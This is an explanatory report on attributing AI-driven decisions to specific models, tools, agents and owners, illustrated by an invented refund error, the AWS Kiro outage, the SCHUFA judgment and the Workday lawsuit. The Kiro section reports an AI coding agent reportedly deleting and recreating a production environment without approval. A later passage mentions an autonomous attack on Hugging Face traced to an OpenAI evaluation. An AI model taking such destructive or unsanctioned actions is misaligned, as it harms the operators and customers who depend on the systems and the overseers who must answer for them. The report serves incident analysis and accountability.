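# Tracing which models, tools and agents contributed to an AI decision

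## What takes part in an automated decision, and what a record must name

Tracing an AI decision means establishing which models, programs, data sources and people contributed to a particular outcome, which version of each model and program ran, and who is responsible for them. Investigators need this after an incident such as a payment to the wrong person or the deletion of a database. The work is difficult because an AI system is rarely a single model. A language model on its own turns text into more text. An AI agent is a language model plus the software that gives it instructions, carries out the actions it requests and feeds the results back to it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that each part of an agent has its own inputs and outputs, including the filters and the code that parses the model's answers, and that investigators need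 the log of every part to judge how it contributed.

The idea is older than language-model agents. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed recording the chain of inputs to an automated decision, the decision itself and its knock-on effects, across every system involved. It was written with smart cities and rented machine-learning services in mind, where data passes between companies and nobody can see what happens beyond the handover. A faulty sensor could cause disruption several systems away, and the people affected would have no way to trace it back to the sensor. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) added business processes and the state of the workflow to the things worth recording.

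### A refund to the wrong customer

In an invented case, a company sells restaurant equipment to two customers with similar names, Harbour Kitchens and Harbour Kitchen Supplies. Harbour Kitchens cancels an oven order and writes to ask for its 4,800 dollars back, but the company's refund agent pays Harbour Kitchen Supplies. The mix-up is plausible enough that *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support-desk task in which the agent must act on the right one of two look-alike customer accounts.

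The email first reaches the orchestrator, the program that decides which model or tool to call next and what input to give it. The orchestrator sends the email to the company's usual language model. No answer arrives within thirty seconds, so the orchestrator calls a fallback model from another supplier. It also fetches a page of account notes and gives it to the fallback model. Two years ago, someone editing that page swapped the two customers' account numbers. An outside company then gives the account a fraud score of 12 out of 100, where a higher score means a greater risk of fraud.

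The fallback model now writes a request for the payment tool, the function that moves money, to send 4,800 dollars to the wrong account number. A policy filter, a short program with fixed rules, blocks any refund above 10,000 dollars or with a fraud score above 70. This request passes. A formatter arranges it on an approval screen, changing only the layout. A finance employee sees a familiar name and clicks Approve, and the payment tool sends the money.

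Anything that acted somewhere on this path, whether a program, a document or a person, is a participating entity. The refund has nine. Most investigations need a shorter list of those whose participation was material, meaning that they could have changed the outcome or had authority to allow or stop it. Three rough tests help to draw up that list. An entity passes the path test if it acted, or supplied something that another step used, between the email and the payment. It passes the change test if replacing it with another plausible entity, such as a corrected page or a different model, would have changed the payment. It passes the authority test if it had the power to allow or stop the payment.

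| Entity | Path test | Change test | Authority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Yes | Probably: a longer wait would have kept the usual model in play | No |
| Usual model | Yes, though it gave no answer | Possibly | No |
| Fallback model | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Account notes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fraud score | Yes | Only with a score above 70 | No |
| Policy filter | Yes | No: its rules ignore the payee | Yes |
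| Formatter | Yes | No | No |
| Human approver | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Payment tool | Yes | No | No |

The account notes caused the money to go to the wrong place, although they had no control over the payment. The filter did have control and worked as its rules required, but it made no difference to the outcome. The formatter and the payment tool took part but were not material.

The list leaves out the payment tool, even though no money moves without it, because the change test replaces an entity with another working one rather than deleting it. Any ordinary payment tool would have paid the account number in the request. If the test deleted entities instead, nearly every link in the chain would pass and the list would be no shorter. The exclusion does depend on the tool having worked as its name implies. A tampered tool that sent money elsewhere would go to the top of the list, and so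 would a formatter that dropped the account number from the screen. An investigator therefore has to know exactly which tool and which formatter ran before excluding them.

The fraud score's effect on the refund depends on its value. A score of 20 would have changed nothing, and a score of 75 would have blocked the refund. The EU's Court of Justice considers a slightly different factor, how heavily the company that receives a score relies on it.

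### Answering the change test

One run can't settle the change test, because a language model can answer the same question differently the next time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that goes back to one step of a failed run, generates that step again with the same model, lets the run continue, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. An investigator of the refund could do something similar with the account notes. If the fallback model picked the wrong account in 90 of 100 re-runs with the old page and in 3 of 100 with a corrected one, the page would account for most of the error. To guard against chance results, *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating multi-agent systems, counts a component as a cause only if the lower end of the 95% interval over the replays exceeds a threshold that the investigator declares with the finding.

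Exact replay requires close control of the set-up. *AUDITA* (2026) achieves it by using models with openly available weights, simulations with fixed random seeds, and versioned tools, and by running one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. A company that rents its models over the internet does not have that much control over them.

Before any replay, *AUDITA* also filters out commands whose effect never reached the outcome. On a strict reading, this would remove the usual model in the refund case, since nothing it wrote reached the payment. But the fallback model ran only because the usual model did not respond, and an investigator who looks only at outputs will miss that.

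Redundancy is a bigger problem. Suppose the customer database contained the same swapped number, and the fallback model read both the database and the page. Correcting only one would still leave the other to mislead the model, so each scores near zero on the change test even though together they explain the error. *HANSARD* warns that an attacker can exploit this by spreading a harmful act over several agents. *AUDITA* addresses the problem by looking for the smallest set of things whose joint change would have prevented the outcome. Each member of the set receives a grade of 1 divided by the sum of the set's size and the number of other factors the test has to hold fixed. The page and the database would each receive one half if nothing else were held fixed.

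Sometimes the harm can't be traced to a small set of contributors either. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, call this diffuse causation, where harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions and an investigator can attribute it only to the participating agents together. They distinguish it from cases where the record is incomplete and cases where the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify. Better records help with the latter two. Benchmarks for automated blame-finding mostly assume that there is a single decisive step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

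The authority test also needs evidence. An Approve button shows what the approver was supposed to control, but the software behind it may behave differently. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four public workflows on n8n, an automation platform, that carried out the protected action even after the reviewer clicked Reject.

### Traces, and the holes in them

The usual record of a run is a trace, which links the run's steps. The record of each step is called a span. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for these records. In the example in its *Traces* documentation, each span has the ID of its trace, its own ID, the ID of its parent span (the top span has none), a start time, an end time and attributes, which are free fields that can hold details such as a model's name. For the refund, the top span would cover the whole case, and the spans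 beneath it would record the two model calls, the search for the account notes and the payment.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that a span record the actor, its inputs, the action it intended, the request to the tool, the tool's response, the resulting state, the outcome of any check and how the step ended. A retry should also name the attempt it repeats and the reason for repeating it. The fallback model's span would then point back to the call that timed out. Otherwise, a reader of the trace could easily conclude that the company had chosen the fallback model for refunds.

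The fraud score comes from another company, which keeps its own logs. Correlation means joining records from different systems through a shared identifier. In Google Cloud's *Traces and spans*, the trace number travels with the request from service to service, and the tracing system later collects every span that carries it. If the fraud company discards the number, an investigator has to match the records by another shared detail, perhaps an invoice number or a time. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a case of this kind. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure in 2026, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. The attack traffic contained no standard pointer to OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

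A trace is partial if it lacks steps, or lacks fields such as inputs and settings for the steps it has. Some gaps come from deletion. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both it and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Other gaps are there from the start. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) took one worked example from each of six common trace formats, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, and used a program to check how many of seven properties of a decision a reader could recover. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and the model's reasoning was the only gap that did not depend on the format. These were demonstration examples with a single annotator, so they are weak evidence of how live systems score, but they suggest that a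 company's choice of supplier already limits what its investigators can find out.

### What happened, and what depended on what

Even a complete trace is only a log of what happened and in what order. Provenance records which entities and activities produced a result and how each depended on the others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent records, builds its framework on this difference. The refund log shows that the orchestrator fetched the account notes and that the fallback model wrote a payment request four seconds later. It does not show whether the account number came from the notes, the email or neither. In *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, Alnasir (2026) makes the same point about choices between branches, where knowing that step B followed step A does not explain why B ran instead of C. To explain the choice, the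 record must identify the model's version and input, the rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. In the refund case, this means the score of 12, the cut-off of 70 and the version of the filter that compared them.

Wang and colleagues also grade links by their source. The software can record some links as it runs, such as the fallback model receiving the page. A person or a program infers others afterwards, such as the account number's dependence on the page. The weakest links are those the agent itself declares. If the fallback model had written "account number taken from the account notes", the statement could still be false, because models sometimes cite passages they did not use.

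Finer logging therefore does not turn inferred links into recorded ones, however much storage a company buys. For an auditable agent, the survey recommends logging at the level of steps and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay runs and on an agreed procedure for judging whether evidence supports a claim. Whether evidence supports a decision is separate from whether the decision depended on it. The payment depended on the page of account notes, even though the notes gave no good reason to make it.

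An unaltered log may also be incomplete. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) relies on an earlier result that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing. Brandes's own concern is that organisations tend to keep the inputs and the final status but lose the rule that connected them, so later readers take the status to mean more than it did. For example, the finance employee's click might have approved the amount, the payee or only the existence of a valid claim, and the word "Approved" covers all of these. Requiring a set format does not guarantee that these details are recorded, since the format Brandes tested accepted a record whose rule, scope and limits were all blank.

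### Four things one name can blur

If the log of the refund names the actor as "refund-agent", that name could refer to the type of agent, which is the product the company has run for two years. It could also refer to a version, meaning the release of a certain date with its particular instructions, model and tools. Or it could refer to the running instance that handled this email or, loosely, to the owner, the person or department responsible for what the agent does. A repair team needs the version, the customer's lawyer probably wants the owner, and an investigator trying to replay the run needs both the instance and the version.

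Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, compare identifying an AI system to identifying an aircraft. A tail number identifies one aircraft and leads to its maintenance and incident history, while other facts hold for every Boeing 747. They define an instance, roughly, as one user's chat session. They separate the identifier, a unique string, from the attributes attached to it, such as safety documents or earlier incidents. User accounts and access keys do not identify a single instance, because one account or key can cover many sessions.

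An agent's version is hard to record because its parts change on their own schedules. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the agent (a configured deployment with its own instructions and permissions) and the running process, of which one configuration may have thousands at once. Two agents on the same model can behave quite differently, so the version in a record has to identify the exact model, instructions and tools. If all of these sit unchanging in one body of source code, however, a single code computed from the source is enough to identify what ran, according to *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026). A long-lived agent can also outlast a chat, a model version or the machine it runs on (*Identity Is More Than Recall*, 2026), so its record needs to show which version was in force at each step.

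Reid and colleagues describe how an investigator can identify the agent at fault and still fail to find its owner, because the agent acted through an account shared by several people, served many users with no log of which user each task was for, or has no record tying it to anyone. Sharing accounts seems to be normal practice. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

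A stable identifier is a name that refers to the same thing over time and in every system that logs it. "Refund-agent" is at best a stable identifier for a type of agent, not for a particular instance. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each instance a persistent identifier linked to a named owner, and they consider the technology mature where one organisation governs all its agents. The technology is less settled between organisations. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identifiers for particular instances would work at scale, and Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a chain of agents in which each passes its authority to the next.

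## A disputed contribution: the AWS outage and the Kiro coding agent

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending, went down in part of mainland China. An engineer had been using Kiro, the coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. Two months later the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused the interruption, and Amazon replied that the cause was a mistake in access settings, not AI. The two accounts agree on much and differ mostly over what counts as a cause. A company could make Amazon's main argument after almost any incident in which an agent had too much access.

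### The two accounts

The Financial Times published its report late on 19 February 2026, according to TechTarget, and Amazon responded the next day. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption, according to GeekWire's summary. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and the tool determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. This time Kiro reportedly received the same permissions as the engineer it was working for, which were broader than those of junior staff, so the change went through without approval.

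Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described an "extremely limited event" that affected Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. The cause was a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon argued that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

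Amazon conceded in that last remark that Kiro took part, and its statement did not deny that Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted, so the 13-hour figure comes only from the newspaper's sources.

The size of the outage is less clear. Amazon told CRN that it affected one of the two AWS regions in mainland China (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS bills, objected in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that "one of 39 regions" understates the loss of Cost Explorer across AWS's entire China partition, which is separate from the rest of its cloud. Both could be right if Cost Explorer in the affected region also served the other one, but neither Amazon nor Quinn has shown evidence on whether it did.

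The two sides disagree about the facts of a second outage, though less than it first seemed. Amazon called the claim that a second event had hit AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Retellings of the report also differ on which tool was involved. Gizmodo attributes the second event to Kiro, while TechTarget mentions both Kiro and Amazon Q, another Amazon AI assistant.

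Databases that record the story introduce more errors. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary in which Kiro makes "unauthorized changes". On both accounts, the engineer's role permitted the changes, and Amazon's complaint is that it permitted too much.

### Whether any tool could have done it

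Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. Gizmodo agrees but points out that no person did. That is fair but doesn't settle much, because the three rough tests of materiality require more than Kiro's presence. Kiro passes the path test by Amazon's own account. Whether it passes the change test depends on what replaces it.

An ordinary script would have caused the same outage if it contained a delete command, but not if it only edited a setting. Somebody would have had to write the delete command beforehand, because an ordinary script can't add one partway through a repair. An investigator who replaces Kiro with a script that deletes the environment has therefore assumed the decision to delete, which is the choice in dispute.

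A better comparison is with another engineer in the same role who had the same problem to fix. Amazon's argument is about what that engineer could have done, but the change test depends on what the engineer would have done. To estimate this, we could compare how often Kiro and engineers delete the environment when given the same task. Suppose, with invented figures, that Kiro deleted it in 30 of 100 re-runs and experienced engineers did so in 2 of 100. Using Kiro would then have made the outage fifteen times as likely. If the engineers deleted it as often as Kiro did, Amazon would be right in a strong sense, because using an agent would have made no difference.

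Nobody has published such a comparison. According to Quinn, Kiro ran a teardown-and-replace in CloudFormation, the AWS service that builds and removes sets of cloud resources from a template, but Quinn shows no record of this. If Quinn is right, the operation was fairly routine, and an engineer might well have chosen it too, even though it meant deleting a live system.

The change test gives a clearer answer for the role. If the role had not been able to delete production resources, the deletion would have failed no matter who requested it, so the access settings were material. But Amazon can't rule out Kiro as a contributor by showing that access mattered, because the outage also needed an actor to request the deletion.

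Amazon's position has a more practical defence. Narrower roles would stop a bad deletion by a person, a script or an agent, while a repair to Kiro would stop only deletions by Kiro, so a team could sensibly fix access first. But AWS's *OPS11-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* asks customers to identify all the factors that contributed to an incident. AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)*, a guide to the review that Amazon teams carry out after incidents, recommends that a reviewer who arrives at "human error" go on to ask why the error was possible.

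The guide's method of asking "why" about five times in succession works less well when a question has two true answers. The environment disappeared both because Kiro issued the deletion and because the role allowed it. A reviewer who pursues only the role will produce a good list of access repairs, but will drop the agent from the review without showing that it was irrelevant.

Amazon had described ordinary automation differently two months earlier. According to Engadget, it blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025. The cases differ because a bug is a defect and Amazon says Kiro had none, but an agent can contribute to an outage while working as designed.

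The authority test depends on what the engineer saw. AWS told CRN that Kiro requests authorization by default and that users configure which actions it can take. That describes Kiro's normal behavior but doesn't establish what happened in December. If Kiro asked and the engineer approved the deletion, "user error" is a much better description. If the engineer had turned off the requests, nobody reviewed the deletion before it ran, which would fit the employees' account.

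In March 2026 Amazon made the same argument about its retail website, which had several outages within a week, but this time it described the chain of events itself. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. That explains how far the damage spread better than how it started. The wiki had much the same role as the wrong page of account notes in the refund case, and the AI tool passed the wiki's error on to the engineer. A tool that flagged the page's age might have prevented the mistake.

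Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, Amazon removed the reference before the meeting about them. The edit may have corrected a mistake or hidden a finding. Readers could tell which from a version history that gave a reason for each change.

### When an agent appears in the logs as an employee

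When a cloud service receives a request, it checks the credential that signed it, looks up what the attached role may do, performs or refuses the action, and logs the role. These checks don't establish who issued the request. A coding agent on an engineer's computer often runs commands with the credentials the engineer has already signed in with, so a deletion by the agent can leave nearly the same log entry as one the engineer typed. The entry accurately records whose authority the request used, but a reader can easily mistake it for a record of who made the decision.

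Amazon has not published the logs, so it isn't known how the December deletion appears in them. If Kiro was treated as an extension of its operator, as Gizmodo reports, its use of the operator's credentials would also explain the missing approval, because an exemption meant for a trusted engineer would have applied to any program that engineer ran.

The "user agent" field in CloudTrail, the AWS service that logs activity in an account, helps a little. It holds a short text that the calling software supplies to identify itself. *Top AWS re:Invent Announcements for Security Teams in 2025* (2025), from the cloud-security company Wiz, notes that AWS's development kit now adds how the program obtained its credentials. That may be enough to distinguish a browser login from a server's own credentials. But a modified program can supply false text, and the field doesn't record who asked for the action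 or why.

To separate the agent from the employee, the entry would need five more details:

- **Agent:** the entry should name Kiro as the actor, apart from the role it used.
- **Version:** this has to cover Kiro's release, its settings and the model behind it. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, lists models from Anthropic and OpenAI and four other model families among those that Kiro's servers used by August 2026. "Kiro" alone therefore doesn't identify a model, and Amazon's statement about the outage names none.
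- **Session:** a session number would connect the deletion to the instructions and commands that came before it.
- **Person on whose behalf it acted:** the engineer belongs in the entry too, in a separate field from the actor.
- **Approval:** the entry should give the approver, the time and the exact command approved, or record that a setting had waived approval.

With these details, an investigator could see that Kiro had issued the deletion for a particular engineer and whether the engineer had agreed to it. The investigator would still have to open the session itself to find out whether the engineer's original instruction called for a deletion.

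### The records that would settle the dispute

| Record | What it would settle | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log for the deletion | Which credential and which software issued it, and when | No |
| Kiro's session record | What the engineer asked for, and where the idea of deletion came from | No |
| Approval settings and responses | Whether anyone saw the deletion before it ran | No |
| The role's permissions and their history | How the role became too broad, and whether a correct one would have blocked the deletion | No, only Amazon's statement that it was misconfigured |
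| Amazon's internal review | The full timeline and the factors that Amazon's engineers identified | No |
| Service history | How long the interruption lasted | Only for 12 months, if AWS listed the event |

Kiro's session record would probably be the most useful evidence for resolving the dispute. Quinn reads Amazon's defence as a claim that the AI did exactly what the engineer told it to. That would be a fair defence if the engineer had written "delete and recreate the environment", and Kiro would then have contributed no more than an ordinary command-line tool. If the instruction was to fix a fault, Kiro chose the decisive step. Amazon's public statement is consistent with either instruction.

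The internal review should contain much of the rest. In its guide to these reviews, Amazon asks for a timeline that starts with the first trigger and an explanation of any gap longer than 10 to 15 minutes. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says AWS produced an internal report on the cause but never shared it publicly.

As of July 2026, AWS's list of public summaries had no entry for December 2025, and the most recent one covered the October 2025 outage. The lack of a public report isn't suspicious in itself, because AWS commits to a summary only after issues with "broad and significant customer impact", such as the failure of a large share of a service's infrastructure. An outage of one product in one region probably falls below that threshold. But the threshold depends on harm to customers, so a small outage can stay private even if other companies could learn something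 about agents from it. The AWS Health Dashboard, which reports the state of AWS services, keeps 12 months of history, so any entry for this event will drop off it in mid-December 2026.

Even complete records would not show whether a human engineer would have acted as Kiro did. To find out, Amazon would have to rebuild the environment as it was, re-run the task with the same version of Kiro and the same model, and give the same problem to a group of engineers. A company seems unlikely to go to that trouble over a 13-hour loss of a spending dashboard. Re-running only the agent would be easier and would at least show whether the deletion was a rare choice or its usual one.

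### Safeguards since the outage

Amazon said in its February statement that it had introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The measure fits Amazon's view of the cause, since a reviewer would check a person's access as well as an agent's. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access. In March, Amazon denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

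The Kiro team has since described a workflow that keeps its agent further from the final decision. The agent investigates alarms in the production systems that serve Kiro's users. Somarouthu, a developer on the team, reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and that the team can put controls on the rest. In one case the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the on-call engineer then decided what to do. An agent used this way could still recommend deleting an environment, but a person would see the recommendation before anything was deleted.

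On 1 December 2026, at its annual conference, AWS announced AWS IAM for Agents. IAM, short for identity and access management, is the AWS system that governs permissions. Kelly's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that the new product gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* describes this identity as cryptographically verifiable and as a replacement for borrowing a human employee's permissions. AWS had used similar language about another of its services, AgentCore Identity, in a post that contrasts agents that have their own identities with "applications masquerading as users". HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* reproduces the post.

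The day after the announcement, it was still unclear how the new identities would relate to existing roles. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) found no description of the mechanism and warned that an agent running under a broad role would still have that role's access. AWS says an agent should have "no more access than the person it’s working for". That limit would not have prevented the December deletion, because the engineer's own role was too broad. But a separate identity would have made it easier to establish afterwards that Kiro had issued the command.

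## The SCHUFA judgment: when an upstream score counts as the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that computing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender that refuses the loan "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that computed the score, had argued that the lender makes the decision. The ruling gives a legal measure of material participation based on reliance, meaning how much weight the recipient gives a component. Reliance overlaps with the change test from the refund case, but the two tests can give different results.

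### The refused loan

SCHUFA sells businesses information about whether consumers are likely to pay. Its score is a probability that a person will, for example, repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates it by placing the person in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as the group has. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong.

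SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of Hesse in 2018, lost in 2020, and appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which sent the question to the Court of Justice.

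The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Under Article 15, whoever makes such a decision must also give the person, on request, meaningful information about the logic involved. OQ's claim to a fuller explanation from SCHUFA therefore depended on whether SCHUFA had made a decision at all.

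### How the Court reached its answer

The Court divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Treating the score as the decision made the second condition easy to meet, because SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. A bank employee might still sign the refusal letter, but only after the step the Court was examining.

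The third condition, a significant effect on the applicant, depends on how much lenders rely on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court of Justice accepted that finding and concluded that the score had a "determining role" and so affected the applicant significantly.

The Court also considered what would follow if only the lender's refusal could count as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to give applicants an explanation under Article 15, because it would not have made the decision. The lender might have to give one but would be unable to, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculated the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

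This is a good reason to put the duty on the company that has the information, but a weaker reason for saying that the company made the decision, since lawmakers could have closed the same gap by requiring lenders to get the explanation from the agency. The Court, however, had to interpret existing law, and a narrow reading would have left OQ with nobody able to answer her.

The ruling makes this kind of scoring unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. SCHUFA's strongest candidate for an exception was a German law on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that law because it covers how scores are used, not how they are calculated. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden to settle that point.

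The test also makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on what its customers do. Suppose one bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, while another treats the score as one of twenty things to consider. The same score would count as a decision when SCHUFA sends it to the first bank, but probably not when it sends it to the second. SCHUFA can't tell from its own logs which kind of bank it is dealing with.

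### Influence under the AI Act and in Colorado

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea to decide which systems need regulating. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and systems for these uses normally count as high-risk, which brings extra duties such as logging. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". As Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) sets out, the system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

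- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A program that sorts incoming CVs by language might qualify under the first condition. A credit score would not qualify under any of them, because under Article 6(3) a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's finances, reliability or performance at work, and nobody in the SCHUFA case disputed that the company's scoring was profiling. Under the AI Act, a regulator would therefore not need to measure how much lenders rely on such a score. This avoids a lot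 of difficult evidence-gathering, but it also covers scores that lenders barely look at.

The four conditions concern what a system "is intended" to do, so its maker can apply them before selling it, whereas the SCHUFA test concerns what lenders actually did. A tool sold for preparatory work can become decisive once staff stop checking it. The European Commission seems aware of this. Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification* quotes a May 2026 draft in which the Commission wrote that the conditions "must be interpreted narrowly". Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice has the final word. A case may take some time to reach the Court, because the main duties for standalone high-risk systems now start in December 2027.

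Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that made a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan, or that were a "substantial factor" in making it. The Act defined a substantial factor as something an AI system generates that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. This definition is close to the change test and fairly easy to satisfy, since "capable of" does not require proof that the output altered anything.

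The law never took effect in that form. On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which should apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The replacement covers automated technology that a company uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. A score that staff could have consulted but ignored might have fallen under the old wording and probably falls outside the new one. How much influence counts as material is still fairly unclear. National Law Review explains it as a "meaningful role" in the decision, which is not much more specific.

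The new law also drops companies' duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and leaves that to existing state law, according to DLA Piper (2026). Instead, it requires explanations after an adverse outcome and a right to correct data, both of which OQ had wanted from SCHUFA, as well as "meaningful human review", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026).

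### Which employers had switched the feature on

A California lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, has run into a problem that comes before the question of reliance. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023, alleging that Workday's AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and was rejected every time. Workday's defence resembles SCHUFA's. It says that it supplies software and that employers choose whom to reject.

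Judge Rita Lin did not require proof that employers relied heavily on the software. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 16 May 2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to be notified and to join the age claim. Lin considered the central issue, whether the system disadvantages older applicants, common to all of them whatever weight each employer gave the recommendations. The alleged harm was having to compete "on unequal footing", which comes before any recruiter's choice. Lin described Mobley's theory as participation in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection.

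It is easier to show that software played a part in a decision than that anyone relied on it, and at this stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations. But the software must at least have run, and Workday says its customers may "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its features. Candidate Skills Match, the older feature, grades how well an applicant's skills fit a job, from "strong" to "low". Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, a company that Workday bought in April 2024. Spotlight compares an application with a job's requirements, and Fetch finds past applicants and current employees for open roles.

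Workday argued that HiredScore did not belong in the case because it was a separate product on a separate platform. Lin rejected this argument on 29 July 2025, in the *Order Re Hiredscore Dispute* (2025). The order brought in everyone whose application the HiredScore features had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened", and it required Workday to identify the customers that had enabled them. Lin left the differences between the algorithms to a later stage. Press accounts disagree about what was due on 20 August. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* gives it as the deadline for the customer list, while HR Dive corrected its story to say that Workday only had to propose a timeline by then.

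A customer may switch a feature on and never use it. PPC Land reports that Workday could leave a customer off the list if it could definitively show that the customer had received no scores and had not screened anyone with them. The court's wording also changed, from employers that had "enabled" AI features in the *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) of 26 August to employers that had "used" them in the *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025) two days later. Lin did not treat Workday's list as conclusive, and if it proved incomplete Workday would have to pay for a second check. Under the plan, applicants would name the employers they had applied to, an outside administrator would compare the names with the list, and the lawyers would then ask the employers what the software had recommended for each person.

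Even an accurate list of names might not be enough. The period runs from September 2020 to September 2025, and an employer that switched Spotlight on in 2024 can't have used it on someone who applied in 2022. An investigator therefore also needs the date of the application and the dates on which each setting changed.

The case is still undecided. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that in June 2026 Lin let claims under California law continue because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and operates the tools from its California headquarters. More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by October, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action that could include millions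 of applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

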